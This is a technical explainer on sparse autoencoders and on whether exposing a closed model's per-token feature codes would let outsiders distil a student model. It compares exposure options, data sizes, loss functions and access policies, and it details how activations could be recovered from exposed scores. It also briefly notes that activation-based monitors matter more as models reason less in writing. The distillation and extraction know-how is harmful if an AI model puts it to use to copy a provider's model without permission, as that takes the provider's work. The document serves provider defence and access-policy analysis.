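# Training student models on sparse autoencoder feature activations

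## Sparse autoencoders and distillation: the background

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active features, each with a strength. Researchers build SAEs to make the internal activity of language models readable. At a given word in a prompt, for example, the list might include one feature that responds to French text and another that responds to legal language. Distillation, an older technique, trains one model, the student, on signals from another, the teacher, often to produce a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

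A provider is a company that runs a closed model and decides what outsiders may see. Sparse autoencoders become relevant to distillation when a provider shows outsiders which features fire on each token (a word or part of one). An auditor could use those lists to check the model, but an outsider could also save them and train another model to predict them. Would this copy anything valuable that the model's ordinary answers don't already reveal?

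In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tried something close to training a student on sparse autoencoder features. They trained a model of 1.38 billion parameters to predict features from GPT-2, an open model about a tenth its size, as well as the next token. It matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the direct evidence in general comes from small, open models, so applying it to a frontier model is guesswork.

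### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model passes a vector (a list of numbers) from layer to layer, and every layer adds its results to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and a raw activation $x$ is its value at one layer and one token. The vector has 1,024 entries in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax normalises the scores into next-token probabilities.

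Single entries of $x$ tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. An SAE replaces them with a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the version that OpenAI trained on GPT-4:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

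The left-hand formula is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b$ and multiplies by a matrix to get $n$ scores, one per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result $z$ is the code for that token, which gives the active features and their strengths.

The decoder then computes an approximation of the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Each feature's direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with as many entries as $x$. Together, the directions form the dictionary, and the number of features, $n$, is the SAE's width. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million features for GPT-4. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 32,768 features for activations with 4,096 entries.

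Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets so that the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ lands close to $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the rebuilt version misses. A TopK SAE needs little else, because TopK already fixes how many features are on. Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which zeroes negative scores and keeps every positive one, so they need the second term, a penalty on the total strength of the code. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high $\lambda$ gives codes with few active features that lose information, while a low one leaves too many features on. Gao and colleagues criticize the penalty for also weakening features that should be on. With ReLU, the number of active features varies from token to token, so $k$ stands for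 the average.

The usual score for an SAE is variance explained, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues report more than 99%. Another measure is splice-in loss, the teacher's prediction loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. A good score on either measure doesn't prove that the teacher uses those features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several tests of feature quality.

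### An example by hand

This example uses an activation with three entries, $x = (3,\ 0.2,\ -2)$, and an SAE with six features, $k = 2$ and no offset. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each score is the dot product of $x$ with the feature's direction. The labels are invented.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. French text | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | yes |
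| 2. Poetry | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.0 | no |
| 3. A question | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | no |
| 4. Quoted speech | (0, −1, 0) | −0.2 | no |
| 5. Sport | (0, 0, 1) | −2.0 | no |
| 6. Legal language | (0, 0, −1) | 2.0 | yes |

The code has feature 1 at 3.0 and feature 6 at 2.0, so the decoder computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, −1) = (3, 0, −2). This misses the 0.2 in the second coordinate, which weakly indicates a question. The squared error is 0.04 out of a squared length of 13.04, so if the mean activation is zero, this token is 99.7% explained.

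A ReLU encoder that lowers every score by 0.5 would show the shrinking effect, picking the same two features but at strengths of 2.5 and 1.5. Its rebuilt vector is (2.5, 0, −1.5), and it misses 4.1%.

Six features fit into three dimensions here because opposite pairs share an axis, but French text and poetry would cancel if both were present at equal strength. This is called superposition. A network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which works because most features are off most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied it in small networks trained on synthetic data. Shi and colleagues consider two features on one axis. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, they collide on one input in ten thousand, and a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance of each. A ReLU also helps with less tidy arrangements.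 With three directions at 120° in a plane, for example, it removes all the interference as long as only one feature is on. In a real model, *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) counted about 28,700 live SAE features in one layer of Pythia-410M, or 28 for each of its 1,024 dimensions, with about 218 active on an average token. Sarkar and Deka had set the SAE's width at 32,768, so the count reflects their SAE as much as the model.

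### What a student can train on

The simplest target is text. The teacher writes, and the student learns to give high probability to each token $y_t$ that the teacher wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log p_S(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Anyone who can use a teacher model through its ordinary interface can collect its output text as a training target. This text contains little information, since it gives only one token at each position and omits the probabilities the teacher assigned to other tokens.

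Logit distillation fills that in. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained that the relative probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers reveal how it generalises. For example, an image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.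 They added that a student trained on softened probabilities can often make do with much less data than the teacher needed.

Hidden-state distillation goes inside the teacher and makes its raw activations the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \lVert M h_S - h_T \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the activations of student and teacher on the same token, and $M$ is a map that makes their sizes match. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, with such a map on each side. Matching activations is attractive because intermediate layers hold the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the output layer discards most of this information. Its student, which had the same architecture as the teacher, trained 1.44 times faster on activations than on the best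 output-based alternative.

A richer target does not guarantee a better student. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, tried plain activation matching on five pairs of open models of different sizes, and it failed on all five even though the training loss fell. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 teacher and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student, activation matching gave a held-out perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 55,517, compared with 11.7 for logit distillation. Yang and colleagues also found that corresponding activations in models of different architectures had a similarity of about zero, so their basic method needs the teacher and student to share an architecture.

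SAE codes would be another kind of target taken from inside the teacher, like activations, but their loss functions need separate care. Like next-token probabilities, codes are a list of named items, each with a number, and a student can predict them without having activation vectors of the same size or orientation as the teacher's.

### What counts as leakage

Leakage means the amount by which an exposed signal lowers the data or compute a student needs to reach a given ability. Fix a student and a target, say a certain loss on held-out text. If the student gets there with $D_0$ training tokens when it lacks the signal and $D_1$ when it has it, then

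$$\text{leakage (data)} = 1 - \frac{D_1}{D_0}$$

Tack and colleagues' result is 0.215 on this scale. The fraction would be smaller if it were calculated with compute instead of tokens, because their method uses more computation per token than ordinary training.

The measured savings from codes depend on what the outsider already has. A provider that sells access to text has already exposed that text, so the fair baseline for codes is a student trained on it. Comparing against a student with no teacher would count savings that the text alone could deliver as savings from the codes.

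How much the codes help an outsider also depends on how much compute the outsider has. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that logit distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Past that point, ordinary training catches up. If codes behave the same way, the advantage they give shrinks as the outsider uses more compute. However, all of those runs used public web text. If the provider built an ability with private data, an outsider's ordinary training might never catch up.

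Three other things can escape from a model, and they call for different defences:

- **Weights.** Khanbayov and Kurban note that an outsider can recover a model's output layer from queries alone. That is theft of a component. A student need not get any better from it.
- **Architecture.** The same queries reveal the length of the residual-stream vector. A published dictionary would too, since every direction in it has that length.
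- **Users' inputs.** Someone who sees the codes for another person's prompt may be able to guess what the prompt was about. This harms the user even if nobody trains a model.

### Information and ease of learning

The encoder computes the code from the raw activation and from nothing else about the token. A rule called the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, set out, then puts a ceiling on it. For anything $Y$ that one might want to predict,

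$$I(z; Y) \le I(x; Y)$$

where $I$ is Shannon's mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example by hand, the code has lost the 0.2 and no later processing can bring it back. The dictionary is a separate matter. Training distils it from a vast number of activations (40 billion tokens' worth for GPT-4), so a provider that publishes the dictionary reveals more than the codes for a few prompts do. Even so, an outsider with enough raw activations could train an SAE at home.

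Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which no student has. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can actually run:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The two $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ terms are the lowest average prediction losses that any predictor in the set can reach without $X$ and with it. By this measure, processing can increase usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text hold the same Shannon information for someone who could break the cipher, but only the plain text is useful to someone who can't. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features, which create no new information but can make existing information more usable. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that deterministic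 computation can add structure to training data that a learner with limited compute can extract.

Shi and colleagues show that when two features are in superposition on one axis, a linear readout of the raw activation explains at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it. The encoder of a ReLU SAE is a readout of this kind, so a model that receives the SAE's feature activations doesn't have to apply that nonlinearity itself.

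All of this theory is about predicting from a signal, whereas in distillation the student must predict the signal itself, so the theory only suggests that codes could be an easy target. In the closest experiment on targets, which used probabilities, Khanbayov and Kurban compared the teacher's full next-token distribution with one truncated to the 1,024 most likely tokens, which contains strictly less information. With two Qwen3 teachers, the truncated distribution produced the better student (perplexity 18.34 against 18.62 for the smaller pair). With the other three teachers, the full distribution was better, by the widest margin on Gemma 3 4B (14.3 against 15.4).

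## What a provider could expose, and how large it is

A provider that shows outsiders a model's features must choose how much to show. It could attach a few plain-English labels to each answer, release the raw activations at every token, or choose one of several options in between. Some options that look similar are very different for someone who wants to train a student.

### From labels to raw activations

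This table lists what a recipient would get under each option, using the earlier hand-worked example with a three-entry activation and six features. The attribution scores are invented.

| Exposure | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Labels of the top features | French text, legal language |
| Feature indices | 1, 6 |
| Indices with strengths | 1 at 3.0, 6 at 2.0 |
| Scores before the cut-off | 3.0, −3.0, 0.2, −0.2, −2.0, 2.0 |
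| Decoder | the six feature directions, once for all tokens |
| Encoder | the matrix that computes the scores, once for all tokens |
| Attribution scores | 1 at 0.3, 6 at 3.0 |
| Raw activation | (3, 0.2, −2) |

Labels are enough for an auditor who wants a rough idea of what the model is responding to. They make a poor training target because a human or a model has to write each one by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly and working out what they share. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this is sometimes difficult. Two features can end up with the same label, and a label can be wrong.

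Indices identify features unambiguously. A researcher needs them to count how often a feature fires over thousands of prompts, or to check that the same feature is active in two conversations. But an outsider can also train a student to predict the indices like tags, without knowing what any of them mean. This risk comes from the indices and not the labels, though a provider might assume that bare numbers are safer to release. Labels help human readers but aren't needed to compute the training loss.

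Adding the strengths gives the full code. Researchers need strengths to set thresholds, for example when they turn a feature into a detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built such detectors from single neurons in open-weight models. The detectors were mostly better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a student, strengths distinguish the features that dominate a token from those that were barely strong enough to be included.

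The scores before the cut-off look like a small step up from the code, but they give away far more. They are a linear function of the activation:

$$s = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)$$

This is a set of $n$ equations with far fewer unknowns, the entries of $x$. Anyone who has the encoder can normally solve them for $x$, up to rounding. In the example, the 0.2 that TopK removed is still in the list.

An outsider without the encoder can recover the residual-stream activations nearly as well. If the outsider stacks the scores for many tokens into a matrix, its rank reveals the dimension of the residual stream, and a standard factorisation gives the activations up to an unknown linear map and offset. The unknown map is only a small obstacle, because hidden-state distillation learns a map between student and teacher anyway. Researchers want these scores mainly to see which features fell just below the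 cut-off. A provider could meet that need by publishing the next eight features, which would give far too few equations to solve for the activations.

The decoder only needs to be released once and contains no information about any particular prompt. Researchers use it to check whether two features point in nearly the same direction, and to steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream. Releasing it with the codes reveals much more, because a recipient can then compute an approximate activation for every token. A provider can support steering without releasing the decoder. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that someone can modify a model's internals without being able to inspect them. For example, a provider could accept a request to raise feature 6 through an interface and apply the direction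 on its own machines.

The encoder alone is little use to people outside a closed model's provider, because it takes raw activations as input and they don't have any. A researcher who does have activations can use the encoder to check that the provider's codes are genuine.

Attribution scores estimate how much each active feature contributed to the output. A common version multiplies a feature's strength by the gradient of the chosen token's logit $\ell$:

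$$a_j = z_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}$$

In the table, the legal language feature is less active than the other feature but has ten times the effect on the next token. Auditors want attribution scores because a feature can be active without affecting the answer, and an outsider would want them for the same reason. Tack and colleagues used them to choose which features their student should predict. So the order of the table is only rough. A provider can publish attribution scores without the decoder or the encoder, and they might help a student more than either.

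With raw activations, an outsider can run hidden-state distillation directly or train a new SAE. Researchers also use raw activations to train probes, small classifiers that predict some property from the activation. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activation values if the interface does the computation.

### Layers, prompts and other settings

Two providers that both expose "indices with strengths" could expose very different amounts of data. One might publish codes from ten layers, which gives a student ten targets per token, while the other publishes codes from only one layer. They might also differ in which tokens they cover. An auditor who wants to know whether a deception feature fired anywhere in a conversation needs only the feature's highest strength there, so for a 1,000-token conversation the provider could publish one list instead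 of 1,000.

Who picks the text probably matters even more. If callers can send their own prompts, an outsider can target one valuable ability, for example by sending only hard programming problems. With a fixed corpus, the provider picks the text, knows the exact volume and can test the effect on a student before the release. But a fixed corpus doesn't help an auditor who wants to see how the model reacts to a suspicious prompt, and the provider can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

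Rounding each feature's activation strength is the simplest control. Eight bits allow 256 levels, one bit separates strong from weak, and zero bits leave only the feature indices.

Restricting the list of features removes much more of the data. Suppose a provider has a dictionary of 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token, and exposes only 500 safety-related ones. If those 500 fire about as often as the rest, each token has an average of about 0.5 active features from the list, and most tokens have none.

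A less obvious setting is whether the provider keeps the feature numbering stable. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted providers to keep old model versions available so that others could reproduce their results. The same stability would let an outsider pool codes over many months. If the provider retrains the SAE and the numbers change meaning, the old codes no longer match the new ones. A provider has to test which of these settings slow a student model's learning.

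### What laboratories publish now

The best-known releases of features from closed models are the viewers that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, respectively. A visitor could pick a feature and read snippets of text on which it fired. This gives only a few tokens for each feature, from text the laboratory chose, whereas training a student model would require every active feature for each token.

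Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) described Google DeepMind's turn to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitors that only read a model's text may catch less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

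The natural language autoencoder is one tool for reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A copy of the model describes an activation in a few paragraphs of English, and a second, shortened copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

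Treating such descriptions as harmless summaries would therefore be a mistake, but an outsider couldn't get the same figure from them, because the network that does the rebuilding started as a copy of the teacher's early layers, which the outsider doesn't have. The descriptions also contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Still, an outsider could train a student on the descriptions as ordinary text, without a special loss function.

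Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show selected descriptions of activations from Claude models, and the trained tools they released are for open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, hosts these tools and accepts others that its users have trained. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released an improved lens in *Circuits Updates* and demonstrated it on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The lens is a linear map that reads out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. There are also SAE suites for open models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, first released in 2024. Shone and Dunlap use a model's neurons, which need no dictionary, so anyone who can download a model can use them.

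None of these releases gives outsiders per-token codes from a closed model, so any assessment of the risk concerns access that a provider might offer. Anthropic already uses text descriptions in its own audits, so laboratories may well offer those before codes.

### What access proposals say about copying

Proposals for outside access to closed models discuss internals at length but have very little on features. In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine studied open models, and two mixed several kinds of access.

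The core functions that Bucknall and Trager recommend for a research API include output logits and fine-tuning but not activations. Their interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could support work on internals without revealing too much about the model. One thought researchers could map where computations happen in a model without seeing the numerical values. Another objected that any such map would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

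Bucknall and Trager observe that developers can cheaply improve a weaker model by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's outputs, so even access to text outputs alone can spread capabilities. They suggest giving deeper access only to more trusted researchers, and only as much as each project needs.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, partly because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. At the black-box level, an evaluator sees only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internals, such as log-probabilities or hidden activations. White-box access adds gradients, fine-tuning and full activations. Sparse autoencoder codes would fit best at the grey-box level.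 Attribution scores are harder to place because they are computed from a gradient that the evaluator would not see. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks with technical and legal safeguards, for example by offering white-box tools through an API that never releases the weights.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers risk in the most detail. The paper is from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Hurel and colleagues rate how much different types of access contribute to different types of risk. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and a medium rating means the access helps but is not the main route.

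| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs, including logits | medium | low |
| Reading internals: activations, weights, architecture | high | medium |

The matrix by Hurel and colleagues has no row for SAE features, and the nearest match is the row for reading internals. That row is rated high for theft because someone could copy the weights or the architecture. SAE codes contain no weights, so the rating is misleading for them. Hurel and colleagues list distillation as a risk only for queries and outputs, so the matrix has no rating for a student trained on activations or codes. They define "capability reconstruction" as learning enough about the training process to build a similar model, so it doesn't cover that case either. They call all the ratings indicative and open to revision.

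Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. They suggest controls such as reviewing query patterns, limiting each interface to a defined task, and contractually banning "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. The ban would be awkward to apply to codes, because an auditor who saves codes so that a colleague can check the analysis has the same file an outsider would use to train a student.

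### Bits per token

Take a small model with a residual stream of 768 entries. At 16 bits per entry, a raw activation takes 12,288 bits. Now take an SAE with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Since 32,768 is $2^{15}$, each index takes 15 bits, and with 8 bits per strength the code takes

$$32 \times (15 + 8) = 736 \text{ bits},$$

about 17 times less than the activation.

It can shrink further. The 32 indices mean the same thing in any order, so a list wastes space on the ordering. Numbering the possible sets of features takes only

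$$\log_2 \binom{32{,}768}{32} \approx 362 \text{ bits}$$

for the indices, down from 480, or 618 with the strengths. For comparison, twenty next-token probabilities at 32 bits each take 640 bits. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, naming the twenty tokens takes another 340.

For a frontier-sized case, assume a residual stream of 16,384 entries, 128 active features and a dictionary of $2^{24}$ (16.8 million) features, close to the largest that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. All the figures in the table are for one layer.

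| Signal | Small: bits per token | Small: a billion tokens | Large: bits per token | Large: a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 17 | 2.1 GB | 17 | 2.1 GB |
| Twenty probabilities, without token names | 640 | 80 GB | 640 | 80 GB |
| Code, indices as a set | 618 | 77 GB | 3,380 | 422 GB |
| Code, indices as a list | 736 | 92 GB | 4,096 | 512 GB |
| Raw activation | 12,288 | 1.5 TB | 262,144 | 33 TB |
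| All scores before the cut-off, at 16 bits | 524,288 | 66 TB | 268 million | 34 PB |

In the large case, the code is 64 times smaller than the activation, or 78 times if the indices form a set. But these ratios depend heavily on the assumed number of active features. Sarkar and Deka's SAE for Pythia-410M had about 218 active features per token on average. At 23 bits each, these take 5,014 bits, compared with 16,384 for the activation, so the code is only about three times smaller.

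The decoder's size is fixed, however many tokens the provider exposes. At 16 bits per entry, it takes 50 MB for the small model and 550 GB for the large one, which is slightly more than the large model's codes for a billion tokens. A 1,000-character text description, like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, takes 8,000 bits as plain text. That is more than ten times the size of the small model's code for a token, although compression would narrow the gap.

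A provider can't rely on the size of the data to prevent copying. A billion tokens of codes from the small model would fit on a memory card, and even the large model's raw activations would fit on a few hard drives. Limiting access to a few days doesn't help much either. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Collecting a billion tokens in five days takes about 2,300 tokens a second, so to prevent it the provider would need to cap the rate or the total.

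Size is a much worse guide to what a student could learn. The full list of scores is 43 times larger than the small model's activation but holds no more information, since the encoder computes it from that activation. Text is the smallest signal in the table, yet language models do most of their learning from it. Reinforcement learning can work with a single bit per answer, marking it right or wrong.

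The size of a signal doesn't determine how much a student can learn from it. A random 618-bit string attached to every token would be the same size as the small model's code, but it would teach a student nothing. Codes from a very early layer might be nearly as useless if they mostly repeated which token the model had just read, since the outsider already has the text. Twenty probabilities take up about as much space as the small model's code, so size can't be used to tell which would teach a student more. The probabilities describe the prediction on which a student's score depends, while the code describes an intermediate step.

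## Turning feature activations into a training loss

An outsider with a file of codes still needs a loss function, a number that falls as the student gets closer to the codes. Training minimises it alongside the ordinary next-token loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the codes count:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}$$

There are five main ways to build the feature loss. They need different kinds of access, so which ones an outsider can use depends on what the provider exposes.

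| Loss | What the provider must expose | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Feature indices | Names the active features |
| Strength | Indices with strengths | Predicts how strong each feature is |
| Shared encoder | Codes and the encoder | Produces an activation that the teacher's encoder turns into the same code |
| Reconstruction | Codes and the decoder | Matches the activation rebuilt from the code |
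| Own dictionary | Indices, ideally with strengths | Learns its own feature directions and uses them as the teacher uses its own |

The token from the earlier hand-worked example shows how the first three behave. Suppose a half-trained student gives the six features these scores:

| Feature | Teacher's code | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. French text | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2. Poetry | 0 | −2.0 |
| 3. A question | 0 | 0.5 |
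| 4. Quoted speech | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5. Sport | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6. Legal language | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The student ranks French text first, as it should, but puts sport second and gives legal language a negative score.

### Naming the active features

The simplest loss ignores strengths and treats the active features as labels. The outsider adds a prediction head to the student, a matrix that turns its activation at some layer into one score per feature. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$, and the loss is the average cross-entropy over the set $A$ of features that are active in the teacher:

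$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A} \log p_j$$

For the example student, softmax gives French text a probability of 57% and legal language 3%. Their losses are 0.55 and 3.55, which average 2.05. Gradient descent would mostly raise the score for legal language and lower the score for sport. Because the two active features have to share the probability, the loss can't go below $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With 32 active features, the minimum would be $\ln 32$, or 3.47.

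The outsider can build the head for a student of any width. Tack and colleagues used this loss with four labels per token. Its main drawback is that it ignores activation strengths, so a token with legal language at 0.1 gives the same target as one with legal language at 2.0. An outsider who has the strengths can restore some of this information by making the target probabilities proportional to them, here 60% and 40%.

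With a large dictionary, the head needs a lot of memory and compute. For 32,768 features and a student with 2,048 entries in its residual stream, the head has 67 million weights. For 16.8 million features and a student with 4,096 entries, it has 69 billion, probably more than the student itself has. The outsider would have to drop most of the features or score only a sample of them at each step.

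Rare features are also hard to learn. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm) that was among the easiest to interpret. It was active on 159 of 500,000 token positions, so a training batch of 4,096 tokens would include it about once. The loss can fall substantially even if the student learns only the common features.

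### Predicting the strengths

To use the strengths directly, the outsider can train the head to output them, with squared error over all $n$ features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - z_j)^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the student's score and $z_j$ the teacher's strength, which is zero for inactive features. The example student's squared errors add up to 15.5. A head that always outputs zero gets 13, so it beats the student even though it has detected nothing. (A ReLU on the student's scores would cut its total to 6.25, but then legal language would get no gradient, because a small change to a negative score wouldn't change the output.)

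The imbalance is much worse with a realistic dictionary. If 32 of 32,768 features are active, only about 0.1% of the targets differ from zero. If each active feature has a strength of 1, predicting zero everywhere gives a total squared error of 32. A student that gets all 32 active features exactly right, but is off by 0.05 on each of the other 32,736, has a total squared error of 82. Because of this class imbalance, the quickest way to lower the loss early in training is to predict close to zero for every feature. Replacing squared error with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each feature doesn't solve the problem, because always answering "off" is right 99.9% of the time.

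The obvious fix is to count only the features that are active in the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{active}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A} (s_j - z_j)^2$$

Now the example student gets 5 and the head that outputs zero gets 6.5, which is the right order. But this version never penalises false alarms, so a head could do well by outputting each feature's typical strength on every token, whatever the text. An outsider would need to penalise false alarms too, for example by adding the naming loss or a random sample of inactive features on each token. Zhang and colleagues added a cosine loss over the whole feature vector.

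### Sharing the teacher's encoder

An outsider who has the encoder doesn't need a prediction head. The student's own activation can go through the teacher's frozen encoder, and the loss compares the two codes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \big\lVert \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(M h_S - b)\big) - z \big\rVert_2^2$$

As in hidden-state distillation, $M$ maps the student's activation $h_S$ to the teacher's size. If the student started as a copy of the teacher, $M$ is usually unnecessary. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested whether an SAE can be reused on a fine-tuned copy of its model, using Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. An SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

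Two separately trained models need a map between their activations even if those activations have the same size. Han (2026) points out in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* that rotating a model's activations and applying the opposite rotation to the weights that read them leaves the output unchanged. This holds exactly in simple networks and approximately in transformers. The third entry of one model's activation therefore has no particular relation to the third entry of another's, and the teacher's encoder would produce meaningless output from the student's raw activations.

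Swift and Psounis (2026) suspect in *KDFP* that a map learned during training may absorb what the student was supposed to learn. The map is discarded after training, so the student would lose whatever the map had absorbed. Their tests, which used raw activations, don't settle the matter. They compared maps trained alongside the student with maps frozen beforehand, some of them random, on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. The frozen maps scored slightly higher in one round (41.7% against 41.3%) and slightly lower in another (41.5% against 41.6%). The student had scored 41.6% before any of this training, so the differences look like noise. Han recommends a simple linear map, because a deep network could produce the teacher's structure even from an unrelated student.

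### The gradient problem

The cut-off in the encoder causes a more serious problem. Suppose the example student's activation is (2, 0.5, 1) after the map. The teacher's encoder turns this into the six scores in the table, and TopK keeps French text at 2 and sport at 1. Comparing the codes gives an error of 1 for French text, 1 for sport and 4 for the missing legal language, or 6 in total.

The gradient raises the French-text activation and lowers the sport activation, but it has no direct effect on the legal-language activation, because a slightly higher score for that feature would still fall below the cut-off and leave the code and the loss unchanged. If training moved the three entries directly in small steps, it would stall at (3, 0, 0), with legal language still missing and a loss of 4. A ReLU encoder has the same problem with any feature whose score is negative.

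SAE training has the same problem, because features that are never selected get no gradient from the reconstruction error and so stay dead. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains the inactive features to predict what the active ones missed. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) also uses an auxiliary loss to keep its concepts from going inactive. Without it, measures of the concepts' quality and coverage levelled off or declined during training. But these losses work by changing the encoder, which is frozen when training a student.

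A student can avoid the problem if the loss compares scores from before the cut-off, as Zhang and colleagues did. Mansourian and colleagues list two similar, earlier methods from image research. One matches features before the activation function, and the other matches the boundary at which neurons switch on. An outsider would have difficulty using such a loss, because a provider has good reason to withhold the teacher's scores from before the cut-off. The raw activation can be recovered from this dense list.

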